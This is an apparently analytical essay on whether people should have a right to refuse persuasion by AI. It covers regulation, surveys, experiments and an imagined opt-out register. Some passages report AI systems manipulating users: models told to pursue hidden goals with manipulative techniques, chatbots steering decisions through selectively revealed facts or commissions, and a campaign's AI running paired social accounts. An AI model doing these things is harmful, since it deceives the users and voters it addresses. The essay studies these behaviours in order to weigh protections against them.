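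None of the controls in the table stops an assistant from arguing for a position. A user can ask it not to with a standing instruction, such as "don't give me political opinions unless I ask", which ChatGPT and Claude can both store. This may be the closest thing most people have to a right to decline. It is free, can be as specific as the user likes, and leaves the rest of the assistant working. But it is only a request to the model, and the company has no duty to honour it. If another company has built a product on the model, that company's instructions would normally take priority over the user's.

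### Whether duties on companies protect people better

Many European campaigners and scholars doubt that individual refusals can do much. Albert, Sax and Helberger's policy brief *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) argues that manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement, and of companies' advantages in power and information. A setting that lets people refuse persuasion doesn't change those incentives, and a company that profits from persuasion has reason to make the setting hard to find. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) therefore proposes that the law presume some addictive designs unfair, and that features that encourage people to spend time or money be off by default.

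Domínguez de Olazábal points to cookie banners, where companies met a sound legal requirement for consent with banners that were hard to get through, and people then blamed the law. Similar controls for AI could end the same way. A company might even use an off switch to excuse a manipulative feature, by saying that anyone who disliked the feature could turn it off.

In *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, Radsch (2026) argues that opting out becomes "functionally impossible" once a few large firms have built AI into devices, browsers and office software. Radsch does not expect voluntary commitments to change this and wants laws that prohibit cognitive manipulation and require AI agents to act in their users' best interests.

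The case for a ban is strong for manipulation. People cannot refuse manipulation they do not notice, and even people who saw tags on a chatbot's manipulative replies almost never told it to stop. A ban protects people whether or not they object, including those who are too busy, tired or trusting to look for a setting. It also spares everyone from repeating the same refusal in every product.

But these bans and duties apply only where there is deception, exploitation, significant harm or commercial pressure. They don't cover honest arguments that a user doesn't want to hear, however often the user asks for them to stop, and extending them to such arguments would repeat the mistake of the Struthers leaflet ban. A duty to act in users' best interests would not guarantee that they could refuse either, since a company could sincerely believe that hearing the argument was good for them.

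Duties on companies and refusals by individuals partly overlap, because a refusal can create a duty. The Digital Fairness Act's proposed ban on pressing people to reverse a decision would work this way. It would not limit what a company may initially offer, but once a customer had decided, the company could not press her to change her mind, and a regulator could fine it if it did. The same design could cover political argument, with a stored instruction in place of the customer's decision.

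## Surveys on AI influence and opting out

A rule requiring companies to honor each refusal would matter little if hardly anyone refused. No pollster seems to have asked people directly whether they want to decline persuasion by AI. But in 2025 and 2026 researchers asked about control over AI, knowing when AI is involved and dealing with a human instead. One experiment also separated people's dislike of persuasion from their dislike of AI.

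### Control, disclosure and a human alternative

Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults from 9 to 15 June 2025 and asked which of two statements better described how they felt about their control over AI in their lives. About 61 per cent chose "I'd like more control", up from 55 per cent a year earlier, while 17 per cent were comfortable with the control they had and 21 per cent were not sure. The question did not mention persuasion, so some of the 61 per cent may have been thinking of loan applications or facial recognition. It also mentioned no drawbacks to having more control, so people had little reason to turn it down.

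In the same survey, 76 per cent said it was extremely or very important to them to be able to tell whether AI or people had made a picture, video or text. Only 12 per cent were extremely or very confident that they could.

How much people minded AI depended on what it had done. Pew asked half the sample to imagine learning that a helpful customer service representative was a chatbot. 41 per cent said they would feel worse about the experience, and 53 per cent said it would make no difference. When the same people imagined liking a local candidate's speech and then learning that AI had written it, 71 per cent said they would think less of the candidate. Both questions described something people had liked, so poor quality cannot explain the answers. People apparently object more to AI used to win their vote than to AI used to fix their problems, though some may have objected to a candidate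 passing off a machine's words as their own.

The poll closest to a right to refuse comes from Johns Hopkins University. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73 per cent of 2,122 American adults wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. Support crossed party lines and included people with the most positive views of AI. In an earlier British survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), 59 per cent wanted clear procedures for appealing an AI's decision to a human.

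People who want a human involved may still want the AI. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans about medical scans in March, 81 per cent wanted AI and a human together, 14 per cent a human alone and 3 per cent AI alone. If Quinnipiac had offered only the last two options, it would probably have reported overwhelming demand for humans. A borrower who asks for a person may likewise be happy to hear the chatbot's advice first and then have someone check it.

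### Support for regulation

Americans also favour regulating AI in general. In August 2026, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 people in February and March, 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

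CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a research centre at the University of Maryland, reports that majorities in both parties favoured five proposals then before Congress. People may back regulation because they haven't been told about its possible drawbacks, but these respondents had considered the argument that it may harm innovation and found some merit in it.

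None of these results shows support for a rule about persuasion. A person can want safety tests for AI models and see no need for a law about a chatbot's political opinions. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) also report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. People with both doubts might want a right to refuse persuasion but not expect the government to enforce it or companies to respect it.

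### Dislike of persuasion and dislike of AI

Someone who objects to a campaign's chatbot may dislike being persuaded, dislike talking to a machine, or both. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, designed a preregistered experiment to separate the two objections. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 1,800 people in Britain in February 2026 and 1,800 in the United States in March. Quotas for age, gender and party made each sample roughly resemble the country's population.

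Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them. They then imagined that a campaign on the other side had contacted them, and read one of four descriptions of the contact. The contact came from either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and was either informational or persuasive. In the informational versions, the campaigner or chatbot explained the campaign's position, answered questions and let people use the answers as they liked. In the persuasive versions, the campaigner or chatbot used "persuasion techniques" to try to change people's opinion and adapted the arguments to what they said.

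The persuasion penalty is the average difference between the persuasive and informational versions, whether the contact came from a human or an AI. The AI penalty is the average difference between the AI and human versions, whatever the aim. The table gives both in points on seven-point scales. Figures in brackets either could easily be due to chance or narrowly missed statistical significance.

| What people rated | Persuasion penalty, US | Persuasion penalty, UK | AI penalty, US | AI penalty, UK |
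|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | (−0.18) | −0.23 | (+0.02) | (−0.03) |
| Threat to their freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid such campaigns | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Bad opinion of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |

Persuasion reduced people's sense of freedom by about half a standard deviation in each country, while AI reduced it by only 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations. Persuasion and AI lowered acceptability by about the same amount, but AI lowered people's opinion of the organisation more. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also analysed the statement "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate" separately, which they had not preregistered, and found that AI increased agreement with it more than persuasion did.

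People therefore seem to object both to feeling pressured and to campaigns using machines to talk to voters at all. A right to refuse argument would address only the first complaint, so people with the second would need a right to refuse contact.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had predicted that AI would make persuasion seem even worse, but their results did not support this. In Britain, AI raised people's intention to avoid such campaigns by 0.67 points when the contact was informational and by only 0.32 when it was persuasive. The American results showed a similar pattern, at 0.51 and 0.25, but that difference could be due to chance. Even a charity that uses a neutral chatbot may therefore annoy people, and it may have more goodwill to lose than a campaign that openly tries to persuade them.

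Unlike the informational descriptions, the persuasive ones mentioned techniques and tailoring, and "persuasion techniques" sounds sinister. Some of the persuasion penalty may be dislike of manipulation or profiling, so the experiment does not show how people would feel about a chatbot that simply argued its case honestly. Everyone was also thinking about an issue they cared about and a campaign they disagreed with. Few people feel that strongly about basic income, for example, so the penalty is probably larger than it would be for most subjects.

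People rated contact by AI as less acceptable and said they would avoid campaigns that commonly used it, yet they were just as interested in talking to the chatbot as to the human. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that interest was already too low to fall much further. But average interest was 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in Britain on a scale that starts at 1, so it had some room to fall. Perhaps people were curious about talking to the chatbot even though they disapproved of campaigns using it.

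### What people do

Many Americans use AI despite their misgivings, and many others avoid it. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 and found that 49 per cent used chatbots, compared with 33 per cent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. One in five adults had used a chatbot for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support or advice. Outside chatbots, 60 per cent said they read the AI summaries above search results.

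*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), by the same researchers, shows that young adults seek the most advice from AI and expect the most harm from it.

| Age | Use chatbots | For medical advice | For emotional support or advice | Expect AI to be bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 27% | 20% | 48% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 25% | 13% | 39% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 17% | 4% | 38% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 11% | 2% | 35% |

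*Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (King's College London, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 2,055 British adults, 42 per cent of whom deliberately limited how much AI they used. Members of Generation Z were more likely than millennials or baby boomers both to use AI regularly and to limit their use of it. The most common reason for limiting use, given by 29 per cent, was concern about privacy, security and compliance, followed by a preference for working as they already did. About 70 per cent thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to.

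That last figure makes it harder to infer consent from behaviour. A person who reads an AI summary because it sits above the search results has not necessarily chosen to use AI. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* found that 48 per cent of the British public would rather avoid AI-based technologies, although more people agreed than disagreed that they would use AI in future.

### Whether likely refusers are most at risk

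Americans who never use chatbots are the closest existing group to people who decline AI persuasion. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 83 per cent of these non-users gave lack of interest as a reason, 79 per cent concern about their personal information and 76 per cent distrust of chatbots' accuracy. Just over half said they did not know how to use chatbots. The Pew survey offered five possible reasons, and a wish to avoid influence was not among them, so it does not measure how many people avoid chatbots for that reason.

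These non-users probably face less risk than most people from a persuasive assistant because they do not use one. They could still encounter AI in a campaign's text messages or a bank's customer service, and they would have less experience with it. A register covering unsolicited contact would help them more than a setting inside a chatbot.

People who distrust AI already have some protection, since they changed their beliefs less in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the AI penalty on future avoidance and on opinions of the organisation was larger among people who considered AI risky. If those people are the most likely to opt out, an opt-out right would mainly serve people who are already wary and would fail to protect trusting users, such as someone who asks a chatbot about her pension.

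Young people are an exception to this pattern because they are wary of AI but use it a lot. A 22-year-old who asks a chatbot for emotional support may be both exposed to persuasion and willing to opt out of it. But Pew measured how often young people use chatbots, not how easily chatbots persuade them. Their wariness may protect them, or it may be about jobs and the future of society and not affect how they treat relationship advice.

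In both countries, people who avoid political conversations were less interested than others in talking to a campaign. But in Britain, the more people avoided such conversations, the higher their interest in talking to the chatbot was relative to their interest in talking to the human. A chatbot may be less awkward to argue with than a neighbour. Some people who would refuse a canvasser at the door might therefore accept the more persuasive system.

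### What surveys cannot settle

Small differences in wording can produce large differences in survey results. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 38 per cent of Americans never used AI for personal activities in November 2025. Three months later, Pew found that 51 per cent never used chatbots. The gap probably reflects the wording rather than a jump in the number of refusers. NORC asked about "AI" and Pew about chatbots such as ChatGPT, so a person who uses AI only in a photo app may count as a user in NORC's survey but not in Pew's.

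Answers also change when refusing AI means giving something up. While 61 per cent of Americans told Pew they wanted more control over AI, only 31 per cent told YouGov they would drop a product if they could not turn off its AI assistant, according to EMARKETER's *AI assistants face consumer skepticism, value concerns*. The questions are too different for a strict comparison. The YouGov respondents were also only predicting what they would do, and the record of existing opt-outs shows that many people keep the default.

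A direct question would have to describe the refusal and its consequences, for example: "Suppose an AI assistant you use sometimes argues for political views you did not ask about. Its facts are accurate. Should the company have to let you turn this off, even if you would then miss some information you might find useful?" Researchers could ask other people the same question about a human adviser, about product recommendations or health advice, or about a switch that cost £3 a month. Comparing the answers would show whether people object to AI, to persuasion or to particular subjects, and how much they would give up to opt out. Researchers should also ask how much respondents trust AI, to find out whether those who trust it most would refuse.

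Even a large majority in such a survey would not establish a right. Most people might like to stop their colleagues from complaining about the office, but they have no right to do so. A small minority would not disprove a right either, because a user can refuse political argument without affecting anyone else, unlike a passenger who wants the streetcar radio off, so her claim does not depend on how many others share it. The numbers matter more to the choice of default, because if most people would refuse, an opt-out system requires most people to opt out.

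## What makes a refusal hard to keep

Whatever the default, a refusal has to keep working in everyday life. Suppose a country opens a public register, and the woman with the budget enters her phone number and email address. No company, campaign or public body may then use AI to argue to her for a position on a public question, or to promote a product, unless she asks. Her entry binds every persuader until she withdraws it. It also covers political messages, which the American opt-outs from sales calls and marketing emails leave out. This design fixes many faults of the older registers, but problems still appear within a week.

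### Monday: help with a budget

Suppose a woman who has registered her refusal asks a chatbot how to spend less. The chatbot cannot look up her entry without knowing who she is. If every chatbot had to check the register, even people who had never registered would have to identify themselves before asking about a debt or a rash. It would be better for her phone or browser to send each chatbot a signal, like Global Privacy Control, that the user has refused persuasion. The signal would not need to include her name, and only those making calls or sending messages would need the register.

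The chatbot must then separate help from persuasion, though the same sentence may do both. Suppose it tells her that a fixed energy tariff would cost £9 a month less than her present one and that prices rose sharply last winter, but leaves out a forecast that prices will fall in spring. Both facts it gives are true, and both favour fixing. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes how a model can steer decisions this way without deceiving anyone, and reports that revealing selected facts often persuades better than revealing everything or nothing. The prosecutor who chose his own forensic tests had the same advantage. The chatbot cannot solve this by including every fact, because a useful answer leaves out nearly all of them.

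Poungpeth and colleagues found persuasive techniques in practically every ordinary reply, so counting them would not help much. But when the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect fell from about 21 per cent to under 4 per cent, and the share that used framing rose by 18 percentage points. A chatbot that stops encouraging users to reflect may therefore have a new instruction to persuade them. This change could prompt an investigation, but it could not settle a complaint about one reply.

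### Instructions, aims and effects

A regulator could draw the line by looking at the instructions a company gave its chatbot, which are fairly easy to check because the company can hand over the text. But a rule about instructions may not reduce influence much. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a question about public policy, finance or health. Some discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and a comparison group read information cards. The researchers told the model to pursue a hidden goal using specific manipulative techniques with some participants, and to pursue one without deceiving anyone with others. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

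A rule about instructions also doesn't cover habits that come from training. In the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, all the models had the same minimal instructions, but Qwen3 used much more encouragement and positive emotion than the others, and Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence.

The regulator could instead examine the chatbot's aims. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) distinguishes a stated aim, such as helping or informing, from a hidden one, such as selling a more expensive product or keeping the user on the service. This would cover aims a model picked up in training, but they are hard to prove. An auditor could test for them by changing who profits. An honest adviser would recommend the same tariff to people with a certain budget whether or not the supplier paid a commission. If a chatbot recommends the fixed tariff to them only when it receives a commission, the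 commission explains the advice.

A third option is to measure the effect. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats a significant shift in the opinion of a person or another model as a sign of successful persuasion and manipulation. By that standard, six models succeeded 82 to 99 per cent of the time in an experiment on reversing attitudes. This test doesn't require anyone to guess at intentions, but it is too broad. If the chatbot tells the woman the true interest rate on a loan and she decides not to borrow, the test would count that as persuasion even though the chatbot did what she wanted. The test also leaves out a sales pitch she had refused to hear if the pitch didn't change her mind.

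| What the chatbot does | Judged by instructions | Judged by aim | Judged by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a hidden instruction to argue for basic income, and moves opinion by about a point | Covered | Covered | Probably missed |
| Favours its maker's products because of its training | Missed | Covered, if an auditor can show it | Covered, if people buy more of them |
| Convinces a user that it is sentient, though nobody planned this | Missed | Missed | Covered |
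| States a loan's true cost, which puts the user off | Allowed | Allowed | Wrongly covered |

Effects can also be measured only as averages over many people, and Akbulut and colleagues found that they differed between topics and countries. A model that passed a test on British politics might still sway Indian investors. Effects are therefore most useful for deciding which products to audit. The auditor could then look for a hidden aim. The everyday rule would cover the company's instructions to its chatbot. When a user has refused persuasion, the company may not tell the chatbot to argue or promote, and must tell it not to.

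The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The register avoids that dispute because it also covers honest persuasion, but it has to separate persuasion from information, which may be harder. A short list of subjects would help. "Candidates, ballot measures and bills before parliament" is much clearer than "politics", though it would leave out a general argument for basic income if no basic income bill were before parliament.

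### Wednesday: a call about a bill

When a customer rings her phone company about a mistake on her bill, an AI may answer, and some customers never get past it. An analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), calls the endless loop of automated replies "chatbot purgatory".

From 1 January 2027, a new Californian law will require businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let customers ask for a human during business hours, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or offer an appointment within one business day. *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that customers cannot sue under the law, but public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for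 each later one. *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, 2026) reports that shoppers in the EU will soon be able to ask for a human too.

The AI may answer first, and a right to reach a human does not stop it from selling in the meantime. A fifteen-minute wait is about as long as the typical conversation in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters. The register should therefore apply during the wait. It should also apply once a human agent picks up, if the agent is reading a sales pitch that an AI wrote for this customer. Neither rule would require a new identity check, because the company already has the customer's phone number and account. California's law takes a similarly light approach and defines a customer by the address on the account, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)*.

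A strict refusal could cost her money. Suppose the company has a cheaper plan for people on low incomes, and its AI would normally mention it. If the AI says nothing because she is on the register, she keeps paying an extra £8 a month, or £96 a year. She can ask whether there is anything cheaper, but people often don't know what to ask.

The best remedy is a narrow exception to a person's refusal. A company could tell her once, in plain terms, that she can get the service she already has for a lower total price. It could not use the exception to offer a better phone that would supposedly pay for itself in three years. Warnings about danger, such as a recalled charger or a harmful mix of medicines, and official information on how to vote should always reach her.

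### Friday: a social feed

A woman joins a register of people who decline persuasion by AI. She later reads a social media exchange in which one account argues for rent control and another objects, wavers and finally agrees. A campaign's AI runs both accounts. Neither account addressed her, so the campaign can say that it never contacted anyone on the register.

Seeing another listener's staged change of mind may persuade a person. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment in which people held a discussion with an AI persuader and a second AI that played a fellow listener. When the second AI accepted the argument partway through, people became more willing to accept it too, and their attitudes changed more than when it held out. Before it accepted the argument, they were less willing to do so than a comparison group, so its doubts seem to have influenced them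 as well.

Only the platform can honour her refusal here, because it knows who is reading and chooses what to show her. It could leave AI-written political posts out of her feed without removing them from anyone else's. But it would have to know which posts an AI had written, and a campaign that posts under invented identities will not label its posts as AI-written.

Foreign senders are even harder to control, because a regulator often cannot identify or punish them. For email, the FTC recommended a system for verifying where messages came from, which it thought might make a register unnecessary. A platform could also verify the people behind accounts that buy advertising or post in bulk, and keep political posts from unverified bulk accounts out of the feeds of people who have refused. Requiring every user to prove their identity would catch more fake accounts, but it would also expose dissidents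 and others with good reasons for anonymity.

### Sunday: a friend's argument

A person who refuses to hear arguments from AI can still hear them from other people. Suppose a friend tells her over lunch why she should vote for a ballot measure, using reasons he got from a chatbot the night before. The argument may even be more persuasive coming from him, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that relationships can make messages unusually effective.

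No law should stop him from repeating a chatbot's arguments to her. He believes what he is saying, she can question him about it, and such a law would apply to every conversation. He could tell her where he heard the arguments, as a courtesy. It would be different if a campaign's app had picked her out of his contacts, written a message about her rent and asked him to send it. The campaign would then have chosen both the listener and the words, so the message should count as the campaign's own under the register.

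Her refusal also cannot protect her from other people's votes. Suppose 20 per cent of voters refuse AI persuasion. A tenth of the rest, or 8 per cent of all voters, talk with AI systems that argue for a ballot measure, and support among them rises by 5 percentage points. Overall support then rises by 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 points. A measure that would have failed with 49.8 per cent would pass with 50.2 per cent, and it would apply to the people who refused too.

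If nobody had refused, a tenth of all voters would have had these conversations and support would have risen by 0.5 points. The refusals of a fifth of the electorate therefore reduced the effect by only 0.1 points. Conversations between friends could easily offset that reduction. If everyone who talked to an AI repeated its case to two other people, and support among those people rose by 1 point on average, overall support for the measure would rise by another 0.16 points.

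These figures are illustrative and assume that all the AI systems argue for the same side. If the opposing campaign did equally well, the two effects would cancel. If the effect faded as much as it did in the ten months after the expert comparison, conversations held ten months before the vote would add only about 0.06 points. The risk is greatest in the last days of a close campaign. Reducing it would take rules that apply to everyone, such as limits on what campaigns may do with AI before a vote, and such rules face the same free-speech objections as bans.

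### The list as a target

A register of people who have refused persuasion would itself be useful to dishonest persuaders. The FTC had the same fear about a Do Not Email registry. It also considered a list of whole domains and a forwarding service that would deliver marketing only to people who had not refused it, but concluded that it could not enforce either effectively. The privacy group EPIC objected that a list of individual addresses would disclose details that the FTC had been advising people to keep private. Even the idea of a registry could help fraudsters, and the FTC had to warn people about emails whose senders claimed to represent one.

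A list of people who refuse AI persuasion could be more valuable to fraudsters than a list of working addresses, since some people would join because they know they are easily persuaded.

Even if the phone numbers were stored in coded form, a computer could recover them by trying every possible number, so it would be safer never to release the list. Companies would instead submit the numbers they planned to contact and learn only which ones to remove. The register would limit and record these checks, and could include decoy numbers that belonged to investigators. If a decoy received a call, the investigators would know that someone was misusing the register.

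The signal from her phone has a similar weakness, because it reveals her refusal to every website. The best protection is for many people to send it. If phones sent it by default, it would reveal almost nothing about any one person, which is a practical argument for making persuasion opt-in.

### When refusing means losing the service

A person's refusal may be worth little if she needs the AI for her job or benefits. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, an essay for the research institute Data & Society, Kane (2026) criticises the usual ways of limiting data collection, which are to switch off settings or stop using the product. Someone may hide her location from a social network but have to share it with a taxi app. If she gives up her smartphone, she may lose touch with her community. Kane prefers the model of medical research, in which people learn the purpose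 and risks beforehand and can withdraw at any time. For a benefits chatbot, that would mean telling a claimant what the chatbot may try to persuade her of, and letting her refuse without harming her claim.

The legal scholar Dariusz Kloza made a broader argument in Völkerrechtsblog's *It's All About Choice* (2021). He thought that using the internet had in practice become an obligation, because people needed it for banking or to apply for social assistance, so he looked for a right not to use it in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. The Court had held, for example, that freedom of association includes a freedom not to join, in a case about compulsory membership as a condition of practising a profession. But the former European Commission of Human Rights had found nothing wrong with making pupils wear a school uniform. Kloza said the question was new for the courts and suggested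 that the simplest solution might be to offer people an alternative. The *Series editors' preface* (Kużelewska and Kloza, 2025) to a book on the subject calls non-use of the internet "a human right in the making" and suggests that it might extend to other technologies.

Two Swiss cantons have already written a similar right into their constitutions. According to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*, majorities of over 90 per cent in Geneva in 2023 and Neuchâtel in 2024 approved a "right to an offline life", which guarantees that public services will never be entirely digital. Swissinfo also reports that the Zurich authorities warned they would have to pay for parallel services, and that 74.61 per cent of voters there rejected a proposal that included this right. The proposal also included other rights, so the vote does not show what people thought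 of this one.

Cost is a smaller objection to a right to decline persuasion. If someone only wants a benefits office's chatbot to stop arguing, the office can give her the same chatbot with different instructions instead of running a second system on paper. It would still need staff for people who don't trust the chatbot to follow those instructions, but probably far fewer than a paper system would need. Employees would also need to be able to keep their employer from knowing whether they had declined, as with attendance at meetings about a union.

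### Persuading people to opt back in

The register lets AI argue with someone who has declined persuasion if she asks it to, and a company could exploit that. Its chatbot might say, "There is a strong case for fixing your tariff. Would you like to hear it?" If saying yes counts as asking, the company can get around her refusal by making her curious. Her request should count only if it is unprompted, and it should cover only the answer she asked for. A company that wanted standing permission would have to wait for her to change her entry.

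*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes problems with consent to AI training on personal data, and much of what it says also applies to consent to persuasion. People cannot foresee everything an AI system will produce from the data they agreed to share. Similarly, someone who accepts "money-saving tips" may not expect an argument about tax. Withdrawing consent also doesn't undo its effects, because a company cannot easily remove the influence of one person's data from a trained model. Nor does withdrawing permission to persuade restore the opinions a person held before.

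Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which agreeing to something now reduces a person's control over her life later. Persuasion is an especially clear case, because once she has let a very persuasive system argue with her, it may have influenced her decision about whether to let it continue. Because constant requests wear people down until they agree to almost anything, Pistilli and Trevelin want companies to ask less often and to protect people by default. Permission on the register could cover one company and one subject, and expire after a few months.

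A 24-hour cooling-off period, like the one for lifting a gambling exclusion, would guard against hasty decisions. But a day is too short for persuasion to wear off, since more than a third of GPT-4o's effect on opinion remained after a month. A delay long enough to outlast the effect would seriously inconvenience someone who had sincerely changed her mind and wanted help before an election a few days away.

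She could instead lock her refusal in advance, for example until the election is over. This is fairer than imposing a long delay on everyone, because it restricts only those who choose it. But she may later learn something that changes her mind, and the lock would then enforce a judgement she no longer holds. Limiting locks to a few months would reduce this harm. So would leaving her free to read the news, talk to people and ask factual questions, since that is how she might find out that the refusal was a mistake. New refusals should take effect at once, because anyone who regrets one has lost only a day or so of argument.

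### Using one's own AI as a filter

The register cannot protect someone from unlabelled posts or anonymous senders abroad, but her own AI might, because it could read everything before she did. Experiments with adviser models suggest it would stop a lot of manipulation but also put her off some honest advice. A filter has more power than an adviser, however, because it decides what she sees.

Christiano and Dai argued about such filters in another online exchange. Christiano expected that automated systems would look at most messages before he did and tell him what effect the sender intended. He thought this could work if his AI was as capable as the attacker's, because it could then also predict that a message would lead him into a mistake. Senders might also have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so that they would be penalized for manipulation even if he discovered it only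 afterwards.

Dai asked what the filter would do about an AI that imitated an ordinary conversation about ethics, perhaps for months, to convert Christiano to an ideology. He imagined a filter that could predict what the real Dai would naturally say and flagged anything else as a sign that someone had manipulated him. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If Dai reached a surprising conclusion, his own AI might warn him that mentioning it would make Christiano's AI more likely to block him. People's moral views would then develop in whatever direction the filters predicted. If the filters were wrong, people might be unable to fix them, because nobody could tell whether a person suggesting an improvement was sincere or was carrying out an attack.

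Christiano replied that he would rather judge the likely effects of a message than guess whether the speaker was compromised. Suppose an attacker's AI thinks of several natural remarks each time and always sends the one that pushes hardest towards its conclusion. After a while, a defender could notice that the errors in these remarks all leaned the same way. But the defender never sees the discarded remarks, so Christiano thought it might be unable to tell a rigged conversation from an honest one in which the good reasons happen to favour one side. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depended on things that other people knew and he and his AI did not. Political questions are often like that, which is one reason to discuss them with other people. He compared the problem to computer security, and said that it did not seem especially hard in principle but might still be too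 hard for civilisation.

Persuaders may also target the filter itself, since AI agents sometimes change their position after reading persuasive text. However, *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) found no reliable link between how easily an agent was persuaded and how much its later work changed. The company that makes the filter could also use it to promote its own interests. A filter that quietly dropped every article critical of that company would influence her far more than two sentences about basic income would.

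She would do better with a filter from a company that has nothing to sell her and does not also make her assistant. It should label messages where it can, hide them only where she has told it to, and keep a list of what it hid so that she can look. Most importantly, it should sort messages by who sent them and why, not by their conclusions. If it hides automated campaign messages against rent control, it should also hide those in favour, even when she agrees with them. It should let her friend's messages through, including the ones he got from a chatbot.
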